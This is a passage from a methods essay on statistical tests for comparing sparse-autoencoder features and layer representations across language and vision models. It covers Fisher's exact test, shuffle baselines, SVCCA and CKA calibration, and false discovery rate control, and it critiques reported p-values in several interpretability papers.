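This is the one-sided Fisher's exact test. It gives the same answer as a permutation test over every possible order of the tokens, and it automatically adjusts for each feature's firing rate. In the example with 30,000 tokens, two features that each fire three times and share two firings have a correlation of 0.67. Two features that each fire 30 times and share four firings have a correlation of 0.13, but both pairs have a p-value of about $2\times10^{-8}$.

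A Bonferroni correction for all 1.07 billion pairs requires a p-value below about $5\times10^{-11}$. To pass, two features that each fire three times must share all three tokens. Those that fire 30 times must share six, for a correlation of 0.20, and those that fire 300 times must share 20, for a correlation of 0.06. Features that fire once or twice cannot pass even with a perfect match, so three is a principled minimum number of firings for including a feature.

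The exact test ignores how strongly features fire, and it treats several firings within one passage as separate coincidences. In huge samples, it also again makes tiny correlations significant. If two features each fire on 4,096 of 41 million tokens, they need to share only nine of those tokens to pass a Bonferroni correction for all pairs in two SAEs of 4,096 features. Their correlation would be 0.002, so the researcher still needs to set a minimum correlation.

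### Zeros and rare features in SharedSAE

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single SAE on four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given feature number refers to the same feature in all four. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers aligned stretches of tokens that decode to the same text and used the activations at the end of each stretch. At every such position, 128 of the 32,768 features are active.

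They computed Pearson correlations over all positions, including those where either feature was zero. They reasoned that a feature firing in one model but not in another is a real disagreement, and that dropping the zeros would hide it.

The control used a separate SAE trained on each model and paired each feature with its best match in another model's SAE. Both features in a pair had to fire at least 10 times. A further comparison matched two SAEs trained on Qwen3 from different random seeds, which gives a ceiling on the similarity attainable when the underlying model is the same.

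| Comparison | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Separate SAEs on different models, best match | 0.43 to 0.45 |
| Two SAEs on one model, best match | 0.77 |
| SharedSAE, each model selecting its active features alone | 0.785 |
| SharedSAE, the models selecting them jointly | 0.90 |

The range in the first row reflects different text samples and training lengths. This row is the most relevant to whether models learn the same features separately. Its values are well below the ceiling, though the ceiling comes from one pair of SAEs on one model. SharedSAE's correlations show that a common set of features can describe all four models, but its training encourages the models to agree. In an earlier configuration, removing the reward for reconstructing one model from another's activations lowered the median from 0.87 to 0.70. The value of 0.90 is even higher, partly because joint selection forces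 the features to be zero at the same positions in every model.

The minimum of 10 firings is low but probably adequate for these medians. If an on-off feature fires 10 times in 100,000 positions and is compared with 32,768 equally rare features, its highest correlation by chance would typically be 0.1. About one in 75 such features would reach 0.2. An individual match could still be misleading if one strong activation dominates the correlation.

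Ognev and colleagues also ran a permutation test that accounts for firing rates. They sorted each model's features into ten groups by how often they fire, then shuffled the features within each group 100 times. The shuffled correlations were about zero, and SharedSAE's median correlation exceeded all of them. This gives a p-value of 1/101 (0.0099), the lowest possible with 100 shuffles. SharedSAE pairs features in advance by number, so the test does not include a search for the best match. It therefore does not provide a chance level for the separately trained SAEs, whose pairs come from such a search.

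Rare features can also dominate a summary across features. SPARC, an earlier method for sharing features between models, has a median correlation of 0.94 when the models select features jointly and exactly zero when each selects alone. Gemma uses only about 7,700 of SPARC's features when it selects alone, and the three pairs that include Gemma still have medians between 0.74 and 0.77 on those heavily used features. The other three pairs cover between 25,000 and 31,000 features, most of them rarely active, and their medians are zero. The pooled median is also zero because these pairs contribute far more features to it.

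An unweighted median gives equal weight to a feature that fires 10 times and one that fires 10,000 times, so for SharedSAE, Ognev and colleagues also weighted features by how often they fire. When features are selected separately for each model, 86 percent of features have a correlation above 0.5, and these account for 96 percent of all firings.

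## Feature spaces in Pythia, Gemma and Llama: p-values from random pairings

Lan et al. (revised 2025) tested whether whole sets of SAE features, rather than just individual pairs, are arranged the same way in different models. They matched features by their activations, scored the matched set using the SAEs' weights, and compared that score with the scores of random pairings. Most of the p-values they reported were 0.00 or 0.01.

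### From matched pairs to one score

Lan and colleagues mainly compared Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m, and Gemma-1-2B with Gemma-2-2B. They used published SAEs with 32,768 features per layer for Pythia and 16,384 for Gemma. They ran 30,000 tokens of web text through the Pythia models and 22,500 through the Gemma models, then paired each feature with its best match in the other model's SAE.

Lan and colleagues then look at the five tokens on which each feature is most active, and discard a pair if any of these is a punctuation mark, a space, a line break or padding. They also discard pairs whose features have no top token in common or whose correlation is below 0.1. Finally, they drop the pairs that share a partner. For layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, filtering by tokens leaves 8,170 of the 32,768 pairs, and removing shared partners leaves 4,796. Across the layer pairs, between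 10 and 30 percent of feature pairs remain, typically about 20 percent.

The scoring uses decoder vectors, the fixed directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ from which an SAE rebuilds a model's activations. These vectors have 512 entries in Pythia-70m and 768 in Pythia-160m, so they cannot be compared entry by entry across the two models. Lan and colleagues stack the vectors into two matrices, $\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{Y}$, with one member of pair $i$ in row $i$ of each, and compute two measures of how well the matrices agree.

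Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, proposed the first measure, singular vector canonical correlation analysis. It reduces each matrix to its main directions of variation, then finds the weighted sum of $\mathbf{X}$'s columns and the weighted sum of $\mathbf{Y}$'s columns that correlate most highly across the pairs:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{\mathbf{a},\,\mathbf{b}}\ \operatorname{corr}(\mathbf{X}\mathbf{a},\,\mathbf{Y}\mathbf{b}) .$$

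It repeats this for further sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, then averages the correlations. Raghu and colleagues designed the measure so that rotating or shifting either space leaves the score unchanged. The features must be paired first because reordering the rows of one matrix changes the score.

For representational similarity analysis (RSA), Lan and colleagues compute the distance between every pair of decoder vectors within each model, then the rank correlation between the two models' lists of distances. The score rises if the features for "king" and "queen" are close together in one model and their partners are close together in the other.

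Middle layers score highest on both measures. In another comparison, between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA is 0.70 for the matched pairs and averages 0.009 for random pairings. The corresponding RSA values are 0.195 and 0.0004. Lan and colleagues also compared one layer of Llama 3-8B-Instruct with the same layer of Llama 3.1-8B, using 10,000 tokens. Only 7 percent of the pairs remained after filtering, and their SVCCA was 0.3.

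### What random pairing tests

For each random pairing, Lan and colleagues keep the surviving features of both models but assign partners at random. The null hypothesis is that the matched pairs agree no better than random pairs from the same two sets.

Rejecting this hypothesis shows that matching by activation carries some information about the weights. It does not establish the much stronger claim that the models share these features, because coarse agreement is enough to beat random pairings. For example, each model might have 1,000 surviving features, half for computer code and half for prose. If code features are matched with code features and prose with prose, but at random within each half, hardly any feature is paired with its true counterpart. Suppose the two halves lie towards opposite ends of one direction in each space, with as much variance along it within the halves as between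 them. The correlation along that direction is then 0.5, while random pairings would give about 0.025 on average, so the matched score would beat all of them.

The filters make such coarse agreement more likely, because every surviving pair shares a top token and most random pairs do not. A stricter baseline would draw random partners only from features that share a top token, or from features that fire about equally often, as Ognev and colleagues did when they shuffled within groups.

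The p-values also don't account for how the researchers chose the filters. Lan and colleagues adopted one-to-one matching for their main results because it gave slightly higher scores for most layer pairs. For layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m, it raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35.

### The authors' case

Lan and colleagues choose the pairs by activation correlation but score them by weights, which is a good answer to the suspicion that the method is circular. Searching 32,768 candidates inflates the activation correlation of the best match, but it does not directly inflate the agreement between decoder vectors. For example, a set of pairs with a mean activation correlation of 0.6 can have an SVCCA of only 0.03.

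They also tested one of the filters on two SAEs trained on the same small model of children's stories. Removing features for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing features for seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73. The gain therefore came from removing those particular features, which match badly, not just from having fewer features. In the Pythia comparison, results were similar with a different text collection or with 90,000 tokens.

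Their tests on concepts address the problem of coarse agreement more directly. Lan and colleagues drew up keyword lists for concepts such as time and emotions, and selected the features with a keyword among their top five tokens. They then shuffled the partners within each concept, so that a random partner for an emotion feature is another emotion feature. Broad differences in topic, such as between code and prose, cannot produce a high score. The table gives SVCCA scores comparing layer 3 of Pythia-70m with layer 5 of Pythia-160m, and layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B with layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B. Each p-value comes from 1,000 shuffles.

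| Concept | Pythia pairs | SVCCA (random mean) | p | Gemma pairs | SVCCA (random mean) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.00 | 228 | 0.46 (0.06) | 0.00 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.00 | 105 | 0.54 (0.07) | 0.00 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.00 | 51 | 0.30 (0.11) | 0.01 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.00 | 21 | 0.39 (0.17) | 0.07 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.00 | 36 | 0.66 (0.15) | 0.00 |
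| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.00 | 35 | 0.60 (0.12) | 0.00 |

Eleven of the twelve results are significant at the 5 percent level. They are better evidence than the whole-layer scores, but agreement on single words could still explain them. If each feature for "smile" is paired with another for "smile", the pairs will score higher than random pairs of emotion features. These results don't show whether the models learned that agreement or it came from the input. Lan and colleagues ran a comparison with a randomised Pythia to address that question.

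A second test replaces the concept with random sets of features of the same size, drawn separately from each model and matched by activation. Every concept passes it at every layer. This rules out that any small set would score as well after matching, but the baseline is easy to beat because the random sets rarely contain each other's counterparts. Even if every one of the 32,768 features had a true counterpart, two random sets of 24 would contain 0.02 counterpart pairs on average. Lan and colleagues suggest a harder test as future work, using equally many well-correlated pairs from the whole SAE. This would show whether a shared concept adds anything beyond a good match.

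Lan and colleagues expected only some subspaces to match, and they report that many do not. Even two SAEs trained on Pythia-70m from different seeds had an average same-layer SVCCA of only 0.376. They attribute this partly to short training, since these SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens and the published Pythia SAEs on about 8 billion. Because the ceilings of 0.376 and 0.94 are so far apart, it is hard to say how close 0.70 is to the highest attainable score for the Gemma models.

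### How small the p-values can be

For whole layers, Lan and colleagues used 100 random pairings and report p-values between 0.00 and 0.01. With the added 1 in the formula, the smallest possible value is 1/101, so a value of 0.00 can arise only if the 1 was omitted. Phipson and Smyth show that omitting it raises the false positive rate. At a threshold of 0.05, a test without the added 1 rejects a true null hypothesis 5.9 percent of the time (6/101) with 100 shuffles and 9.1 percent of the time (1/11) with 10.

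For the comparison of 0.70 with 0.009, Lan and colleagues drew only ten random pairings, at a single layer pair, because the larger models took longer to run. With ten pairings, the smallest possible p-value is 0.09, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold. The matched score is almost 80 times the random average, so the evidence is not weak, but ten pairings are too few for the p-value to reflect its strength.

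Lan and colleagues justify using 100 random pairings by noting that the scores varied little and that 1,000 pairings gave a similar mean. That is enough for comparing averages, but a small p-value depends on the extreme scores, which need more pairings, especially when there are many tests. Pythia has 55 layer pairs if we leave out layer 0, whose results were not significant, and a Bonferroni correction for them would require at least 1,099 random pairings per layer pair. Almost all the layer pairs already have p-values at or near the minimum possible with 100 pairings, so using more would probably lower them.

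In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Their highest SVCCA was 0.73, again between middle layers, while random pairings averaged between 0.005 and 0.034, and they report the p-values as 0.0. One of their other p-values is inconsistent with its score, so readers should check both. For a set combining countries and people, the matched SVCCA is 0.03, the random average is 0.13, and the reported p-value is 0.02. A score that far below the random average should have a p-value well above 0.5, because most random pairings score higher. Son and colleagues interpret the low score as a lack of similarity, but a p-value of 0.02 would normally support the opposite conclusion.

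### Why chance scores rise in small sets

In the concept table, the average random score rises from 0.05 for 228 Pythia features to 0.15 for 24. Chance correlations are larger when there are fewer pairs. For two unrelated lists of $n$ numbers, the average size of the correlation, ignoring its sign, is about

$$\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{n}} ,$$

which is 0.05 for 228 pairs and 0.16 for 24. All twelve random averages in the table lie within 0.02 of this formula.

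The close fit suggests that these SVCCA scores depend on roughly one direction in each model. If they averaged over two directions per model, chance would give about 0.24 for 24 pairs. If SVCCA could use all 512 entries of each vector, it could reach a correlation of 1 for any pairing of 24 features. A high score may therefore mean that two sets agree along one dominant direction rather than throughout the space. That would also help explain why RSA scores, which use distances that depend on every direction, are much lower than SVCCA scores for the same features.

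The SVCCA score expected by chance depends on the number of feature pairs, so no single threshold suits all concepts. In the Gemma models, Countries scores higher than Nature (0.39 against 0.30), but the score for Nature is statistically significant (p = 0.01) and the score for Countries is not (p = 0.07). Countries has only 21 pairs, compared with 51 for Nature. A moderate similarity is hard to distinguish from chance with so few pairs, so the result does not show that the two Gemma models represent countries differently.

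### Features that come in families

Random pairing treats each feature as a separate observation, but SAE features often form clusters, and some are near-duplicates. Lan and colleagues cite earlier work that found smaller clusters inside larger ones, such as groups for particular diseases within a disease cluster. Features in the same cluster tend to be active on similar text and have similar decoder vectors, so once one of them matches a feature in the other model, the others add little new evidence.

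The Emotions set in Pythia is an example. The 24 features from Pythia-70m respond to only 13 of the keywords. Four have "free" among their top tokens, four have "pain" and three have "smile". Lan and colleagues point out that no single word dominates. Even so, the number of independent observations could be well below 24. If features for the same word were exact copies, with $m_g$ features for word $g$, a common formula for the effective number would give

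$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_g m_g\big)^2}{\sum_g m_g^2} = \frac{25^2}{63} \approx 10 .$$

The total is 25 because one feature counts for two words. A correlation of 0.83 over ten independent observations would still have a p-value of about 0.003 by the textbook formula, so this result would probably remain significant.

Weaker correlations might not remain significant once a test accounts for near-duplicate features. Suppose each model has 24 features, made up of six families of four near-copies, and matching by activation pairs each family in one model with a single family in the other. Suppose also that the families' positions in the two spaces are unrelated. Shuffling the 24 features individually puts the 5 percent significance threshold at a correlation of about 0.40 in either direction. But there are only six independent observations, and if they are normally distributed, chance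 produces a correlation that large more than 40 percent of the time.

RSA has a related problem. Of the 276 distances between the 24 features, 36 are within families and therefore short in both models. These short distances alone give an RSA of about 0.34, even when the two models arrange the families in unrelated ways. Random pairings break up the families, so their RSA averages about zero. A score of 0.34 would be evidence that the two models group the features in the same way, but not that relations between concepts, such as "king" and "queen", carry over from one model to the other.

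### Shuffling whole families

A better baseline keeps each family of features together. The researcher groups the matched pairs into clusters, for example by the similarity of their decoder vectors within each model, and then shuffles whole clusters instead of individual features. The researcher can swap clusters of equal size directly. If the sizes differ, they can replace each cluster with its average decoder vector and shuffle the averages.

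With six families of four, exchanging whole families preserves the short distances. The average RSA of the shuffled data is therefore also about 0.34, and only a higher observed score is evidence that the families have the same arrangement. This test is coarser because six families have only 720 possible orders, so no p-value can be below 1/720, or about 0.0014.

The p-value also depends on how the researcher defines a cluster. Broad clusters leave few units to shuffle, while narrow ones may still be related to one another. Because families of features can be nested, there may be no level at which the clusters are fully independent. Repeating the test at several levels would show how much the p-value changes.

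Biologists address the same problem with the Mantel test, which compares two tables of distances between the same subjects. *Identification of genes associated with complex traits by testing the genetic dissimilarity* describes how the test shuffles the rows and columns of one table and recomputes the match each time. Applying random pairing to RSA amounts to the same procedure, with features as the subjects.

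The Mantel test can be biased when subjects that are close together resemble one another (autocorrelation). Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, found strong biases under conditions taken from a real study, and advise against the test when both variables may be autocorrelated. They found almost the same bias in the partial Mantel test, which is meant to control for a third table of distances. Adding a table of family membership to an RSA comparison is therefore not a safe substitute for shuffling whole families.

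Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. *Future Tense and Economic Decisions*, a study of languages and saving behaviour, cites work in which the Mantel test had an appropriate error rate and simulations in which it gave false positives. Critics have also objected to using the test on groups with shared ancestry, which is perhaps the closest analogy to feature families. *Dynamics of Cultural Transmission in Native Americans of the High Great Plains* acknowledges this criticism and defends its use of the test by arguing that geography and ancestry were not correlated among the groups studied. For SAE features, the size of the bias would depend on how large the families are and how similar their members are.

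Restricting the shuffle is one way to preserve the dependence. *Inferential Structure Determination of Chromosomes from Single-Cell Hi-C Data* compares models of a chromosome's shape, in which neighbouring points must lie close together. Ordinary shuffling destroys this pattern and makes the p-value too small. The paper describes an alternative that swaps distances only between pairs of points that are equally far apart along the chromosome. Shuffling whole families of features applies the same principle.

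### Shuffling before matching

Random pairing also stops working if the researcher rematches the features after shuffling them. *Linguistic Universals* (Zhou and Salhan, 2025), a proposal without results, includes a baseline with this flaw. Zhou and Salhan plan to train SAEs on models that each learned a single language, and to run translations of the same sentences through them. They would then correlate the features across sentences, match them by one-to-one assignment, and report the average correlation of the matched pairs.

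One of their three baselines shuffles the order of the features in one model before matching. This cannot change the score. Let $C_{ij}$ be the correlation between feature $i$ in one model and feature $j$ in the other. A shuffle $\pi$ only rearranges the columns of this table, so

$$\max_j C_{i\,\pi(j)} = \max_j C_{ij}, \qquad \max_\sigma \sum_i C_{i\,\pi(\sigma(i))} = \max_\tau \sum_i C_{i\,\tau(i)} .$$

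The equation on the left covers best matching. The one on the right covers one-to-one assignment, where $\sigma$ and $\tau$ each run over all possible assignments. With two features in each model, for example, the correlations might be:

| | Feature 1 in B | Feature 2 in B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 in A | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Feature 2 in A | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The best assignment pairs 1 with 1 and 2 with 2, for an average of 0.7. Swapping the columns moves the 0.8 and the 0.6, but rerunning the matching selects the same two values, so the average is still 0.7. Every shuffle gives the same average as the original, so the p-value is always 1 and the improvement over the baseline is always zero, however similar the models are.

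Shuffling the features after matching changes the score because it pairs them at random. But if the score is an activation correlation, as it is for Zhou and Salhan, this baseline is too easy to beat, because the random pairs were not chosen by a search.

Another of Zhou and Salhan's baselines matches a model with a copy of itself whose features are in a different order. Each feature has an exact copy to match, so the average correlation is 1. This checks the code and gives an upper limit on the score, but it doesn't show what correlation to expect by chance. Their remaining baseline shuffles the sentences in one model and then matches the features. This breaks the correspondence between the inputs but keeps the search for each feature's best match, so it can show how high the best correlations would be if the two models' activations were unrelated.

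## Vision and language models: shuffling inputs and correcting for the best match

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, developed a general correction for similarity scores from the method of shuffling one model's inputs and repeating the search. They used it to retest the well-known claim that neural networks represent the world more and more alike as they become more capable. They compared whole layers of vision and language models instead of single features, but the same correction works for both, because searching for the best pair of layers inflates a score just as searching for a feature's best match does.

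### Why unrelated layers look similar

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. For part of their evidence, they gave pictures to vision models and the matching texts to language models. Each layer turns an input into a list of activations, and two layers count as similar if inputs that are close together in one are also close together in the other.

A common measure of this is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let $\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{Y}$ be the activations of the two layers, with one row per input and one column per unit, and with each column shifted to have a mean of zero. Linear CKA is

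$$\mathrm{CKA}(\mathbf{X},\mathbf{Y}) = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{Y}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{X}\rVert_F\,\lVert \mathbf{Y}^{\top}\mathbf{Y}\rVert_F} ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The numerator therefore adds up the squared covariances between every unit in one layer and every unit in the other, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. For two layers of one unit each, CKA is the square of the activation correlation.

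Two unrelated units almost always have a small correlation by chance. Half of these correlations are negative, but CKA squares them, so they add up instead of cancelling. Gröger and colleagues show that for layers of $d$ units and a sample of $n$ inputs, the CKA score expected by chance is of order $d/n$. If the units are independent and equally variable, it is close to $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.2 for layers of 256 units and 0.8 for layers of 4,096. Larger models usually have wider layers, so their CKA scores can rise with size even if the models have nothing in common.

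Another measure, mutual nearest neighbours, depends much less on width. For each input, the researcher finds the $k$ closest other inputs in each layer and computes the share of neighbours that the two layers have in common. The score is the average of this share over all $n$ inputs. If the layers are unrelated, a neighbour in one layer is also a neighbour in the other with probability $k/(n-1)$. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the chance score is about 0.01, however wide the layers are.

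### A score with chance at zero

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance score without a formula by shuffling the rows of $\mathbf{Y}$ while leaving the rows of $\mathbf{X}$ in place, which pairs each picture with a random text. Shuffling removes only the correspondence between inputs, so both layers keep their width and the correlations among their own units.

They then sort the observed score together with the shuffled ones and read off the threshold $c$ that a score must exceed to be significant at the 5 percent level. With 500 shuffles, $c$ is the 476th of the 501 scores. The calibrated score is

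$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\ 0\right),$$

where $s$ is the observed score. It is zero for anything that chance could easily produce, and a perfect score of 1 stays at 1.

The correction has to divide by $1-c$ as well as subtract the chance level $c$, because chance also inflates the scores of similar layers. Suppose two pairs of layers both have a true CKA of 0.3, the value they would get with unlimited inputs. One pair has 256 units per layer and the other has 4,096. With 1,024 inputs, and with equally variable units as before, the first pair scores about 0.44 and the second about 0.86. Subtracting their chance levels of 0.2 and 0.8 leaves 0.24 and 0.06, which would make the wider pair look less similar. Dividing these results by $1-c$, which is 0.8 for the first pair and 0.2 for the second, gives 0.3 for both.

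Gröger and colleagues tested the method on random numbers. Raw CKA rose with the ratio of units to inputs, while calibrated scores stayed at zero, including for heavy-tailed distributions. The false positive rate stayed at or below 5 percent.

### One shuffle for all layers

Researchers seldom know in advance which layer of a vision model corresponds to which layer of a language model, so they compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 give 768 pairs. If the chance scores are roughly normal, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected maximum of $M$ of them is at most about

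$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln M} ,$$

which for 768 pairs is 3.6 standard deviations above the mean. This limit holds even if the scores depend on one another. Neighbouring layers of one model are usually alike, so the actual maximum is lower, but it still tends to grow with depth, and larger models are deeper as well as wider.

In the max-statistic method, which Westfall and Young published in 1993, the researcher recomputes all 768 scores for each shuffle and records only the highest. The p-value formula is the same as for a single pair, except that it counts the shuffles whose maximum is at least as high as the observed maximum.

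Every layer of the second model must receive the same shuffle. If the shuffle pairs the text about a bridge with a picture of a dog, it must do so in all 32 layers. This preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers, so the shuffled maxima reflect it. Separate shuffles would make the layers' chance scores independent, which would usually raise the maxima and make the test too strict.

Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest score does not correct for the number of layers compared. When Gröger and colleagues did this on simulated models with 2 to 128 layers, the maximum still grew with depth. It stopped growing only when they calibrated the maximum itself.

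### What was left of the convergence

The retest used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their texts, 12 language models and 17 vision models, giving 204 model pairs. Gröger and colleagues averaged each language model's activations over all the tokens of a text, so each text counts as one observation. For each model pair, they took the highest score over all pairs of layers. The table shows how strongly each measure correlates with the language model's capability across model pairs. Procrustes similarity measures how closely one layer's points match the other's after the best rotation. It is slow to compute, so its row uses only 48 pairs.

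| Measure | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard correction for bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Much of the trend in CKA therefore came from width and depth. The search over layers probably contributed, because the version of CKA in the second row already removes most of the effect of width, yet it showed a clear trend before calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. However, the remaining correlation of 0.45 for linear CKA is moderate, and it is imprecise because it comes from only 12 language models, so some convergence in geometry is still possible.

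The p-values would not have shown any of this, because all 204 pairs were significant at the 5 percent level on both kinds of measure. Most had a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles. A picture and its text are about the same thing, so any two competent models will have related activations. As with the neurons in GPT-2, the informative result was the size of the score after subtracting a baseline.

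### Relations and distances

A follow-up, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026), disputes the conclusion about neighbours. It points out that CKA and shared neighbours differ in two ways. CKA is global and depends on distances, while the neighbour measure is local and depends only on which inputs are close. Either difference could explain why one trend faded and the other did not.

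To separate them, You and colleagues used a global measure that ignores distances. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs into a single network. With 1,024 inputs, the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. In the same 204 pairs of models, with the same calibration, this score also grew with model size, and it ranked the pairs almost exactly as shared neighbours did (rank correlation 0.97).

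They then added distances to both measures. Each shared link or neighbour now counted for

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lvert \ln D_X - \ln D_Y\rvert}{h}\right),$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the distances in the two models, each relative to that model's own scale, and a smaller $h$ is stricter. With $h = 0.1$, two distances that differ by 10 percent count for 0.39. At that setting, the average calibrated score kept 39 percent of its original value for neighbours and 35 percent for tree links. With $h = 0.01$, it kept between 5 and 6 percent for both.

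Scores have to fall as the requirement gets stricter, so You and colleagues also tested whether the link with model size weakened. Within families of language models, the average rank correlation between size and the neighbour score fell from 0.74 at the loosest setting to 0.29 at the strictest. For tree links, it fell from 0.65 to 0.13. They calculated p-values by reassigning model sizes within each family in all 17,280 possible ways. Because the same language models appear in many pairs, they used each reassignment for all the vision models at once. Both declines were significant (p = 0.016 and 0.015). The evidence now favours the view that models converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, but agree much less on how far apart those inputs are.

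The strictest setting, $h = 0.0001$, also shows that a very small score can be statistically significant. The neighbour score fell to less than a thousandth of its original value, yet 183 of the 204 pairs were still significant after correction for the number of pairs.

### The same shuffle for features

Feature matching can use the max-statistic method with features in place of layers. The researcher records both models' activations on the same inputs and finds the best match in model B for each feature in model A. The researcher then randomly reorders the inputs in model B, using the same order for all of its features, recomputes all the correlations, and finds the best matches again. This is repeated for each new shuffle. The inputs must be interchangeable units, such as whole documents rather than individual tokens, because consecutive tokens depend on one another.

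Each shuffle produces a new best match for each feature and a highest correlation across the whole table. The shuffled best matches give a p-value for a feature that the researcher chose in advance. If that feature's observed best match is 0.40 and only 9 of 999 shuffled best matches are that high, its p-value is 0.01. A researcher who wants to search all the features for matches can instead use the 95th percentile of the table-wide maxima as a threshold. The probability of declaring even one false match is then about 5 percent.

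Applying the same shuffle to all of model B's features preserves the relationships among them. This matters when SAE features come in families or near-copies. If 32,768 candidates are really 1,000 distinct features with about 33 copies of each, searching them amounts to searching 1,000 candidates, and the shared shuffle gives the chance level for a search of that size. Shuffling each feature separately would break up the copies and give the chance level for 32,768 candidates.

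For activations that are not too far from normal, the size of this chance level is easy to estimate. The correlation between two unrelated features has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the expected best match among $m$ candidates is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}} .$$

For 98,304 candidates, the number of neurons in GPT2-medium, and 1,000 independent observations, this limit is 0.15. The number of candidates has little effect because it enters through a logarithm. In the example with copies, the limit is 0.12 for 1,000 distinct candidates and 0.14 for 32,768. Searching all 9.7 billion pairs of GPT2-medium neurons raises the limit only to 0.21. The number of observations matters far more. With 100 independent documents, the best of 98,304 unrelated candidates could reach a correlation of nearly 0.5.

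The estimate fails for features that rarely fire, because they can match perfectly by chance. They also make the table-wide threshold unusable. If a few hundred features fire only once, some pair of them will probably fire on the same token in most shuffles. The highest correlation in those shuffles will then be 1, which no real match can exceed. The researcher can exclude such features beforehand, or convert every correlation to a p-value that accounts for firing rates and record the smallest p-value in each shuffle instead of the highest correlation.

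### Matching on one half of the documents

Another way to deal with selection is to choose matches and test them on different documents. The researcher randomly splits the documents in half, finds each feature's best match on the first half, and computes the correlation of that pair on the second. Because the second half was not used to choose the match, an ordinary test for a single pair is valid.

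If a neuron has no counterpart among 98,304 candidates and each half of the data has 1,000 independent observations, its best match on the first half will have a correlation of about 0.14. On the second half, the correlation of the same pair will be zero, give or take 0.03. If a neuron has a true counterpart with a correlation of 0.60, the pair's correlation will be about 0.60 on both halves.

The second half therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the match's strength, which shuffling does not. Shuffling shows how high the best match would be if there were no relation, but subtracting that figure from a real match of 0.60 would overcorrect, because chance does little to inflate the correlation with a strong counterpart.

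Splitting uses only half the data for each step, but it also leaves far fewer pairs to correct for. To test all 98,304 neurons on the second half, a Bonferroni correction has to cover 98,304 pairs, and a correlation must reach about 0.15 with 1,000 observations. A test on all 2,000 observations has to correct for all 9.7 billion pairs, and it also requires about 0.15. For a single neuron, the threshold on the second half is much lower, at 0.05, but part of that advantage is lost in the search on the first half. If the true counterpart has a correlation of 0.08, the search would usually pick an unrelated neuron with a chance correlation of 0.14 instead.

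The data has to be split by document, because if an article is divided between the two sets, a coincidence specific to that article can appear in both. The result also depends on the particular split. When several candidate features are near-copies of each other, the best match in the first set may differ between splits, even though the correlation hardly changes.

### Allowing a share of false matches

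The table-wide threshold guards against even one false match, which is stricter than many studies need. A researcher who reports 5,000 matched features may not mind if 250 are wrong. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among all findings declared, and Benjamini and Hochberg published the most widely used method of controlling it in 1995. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest $i$ for which

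$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q ,$$

and declares the first $i$ features matched, where $q$ is the tolerated rate. In this invented example, there are five features and $q$ is 0.05. The last column belongs to the stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli method.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Benjamini-Yekutieli threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.009 |
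| 3 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.022 |

Benjamini-Hochberg declares the first three features matched. A Bonferroni correction, with a threshold of 0.01 for every feature, would declare only the first.

The max-statistic method accounts for dependence among features because each shuffle preserves it. Benjamini-Hochberg uses only the p-values, not information about how they are related. Its original proof assumed that the p-values of features without a counterpart are independent. In 2001, Benjamini and Yekutieli extended the proof to a form of positive dependence. *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power* (2024) describes this condition informally as requiring that a low p-value for one feature without a counterpart not make low p-values for the other features less likely. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* states it formally.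 The probability that the whole list of p-values falls in any "high" region, conditional on the p-value of one feature without a counterpart, must never decrease as that p-value rises. A region is high if raising any p-value of a list in the region keeps the list in the region.

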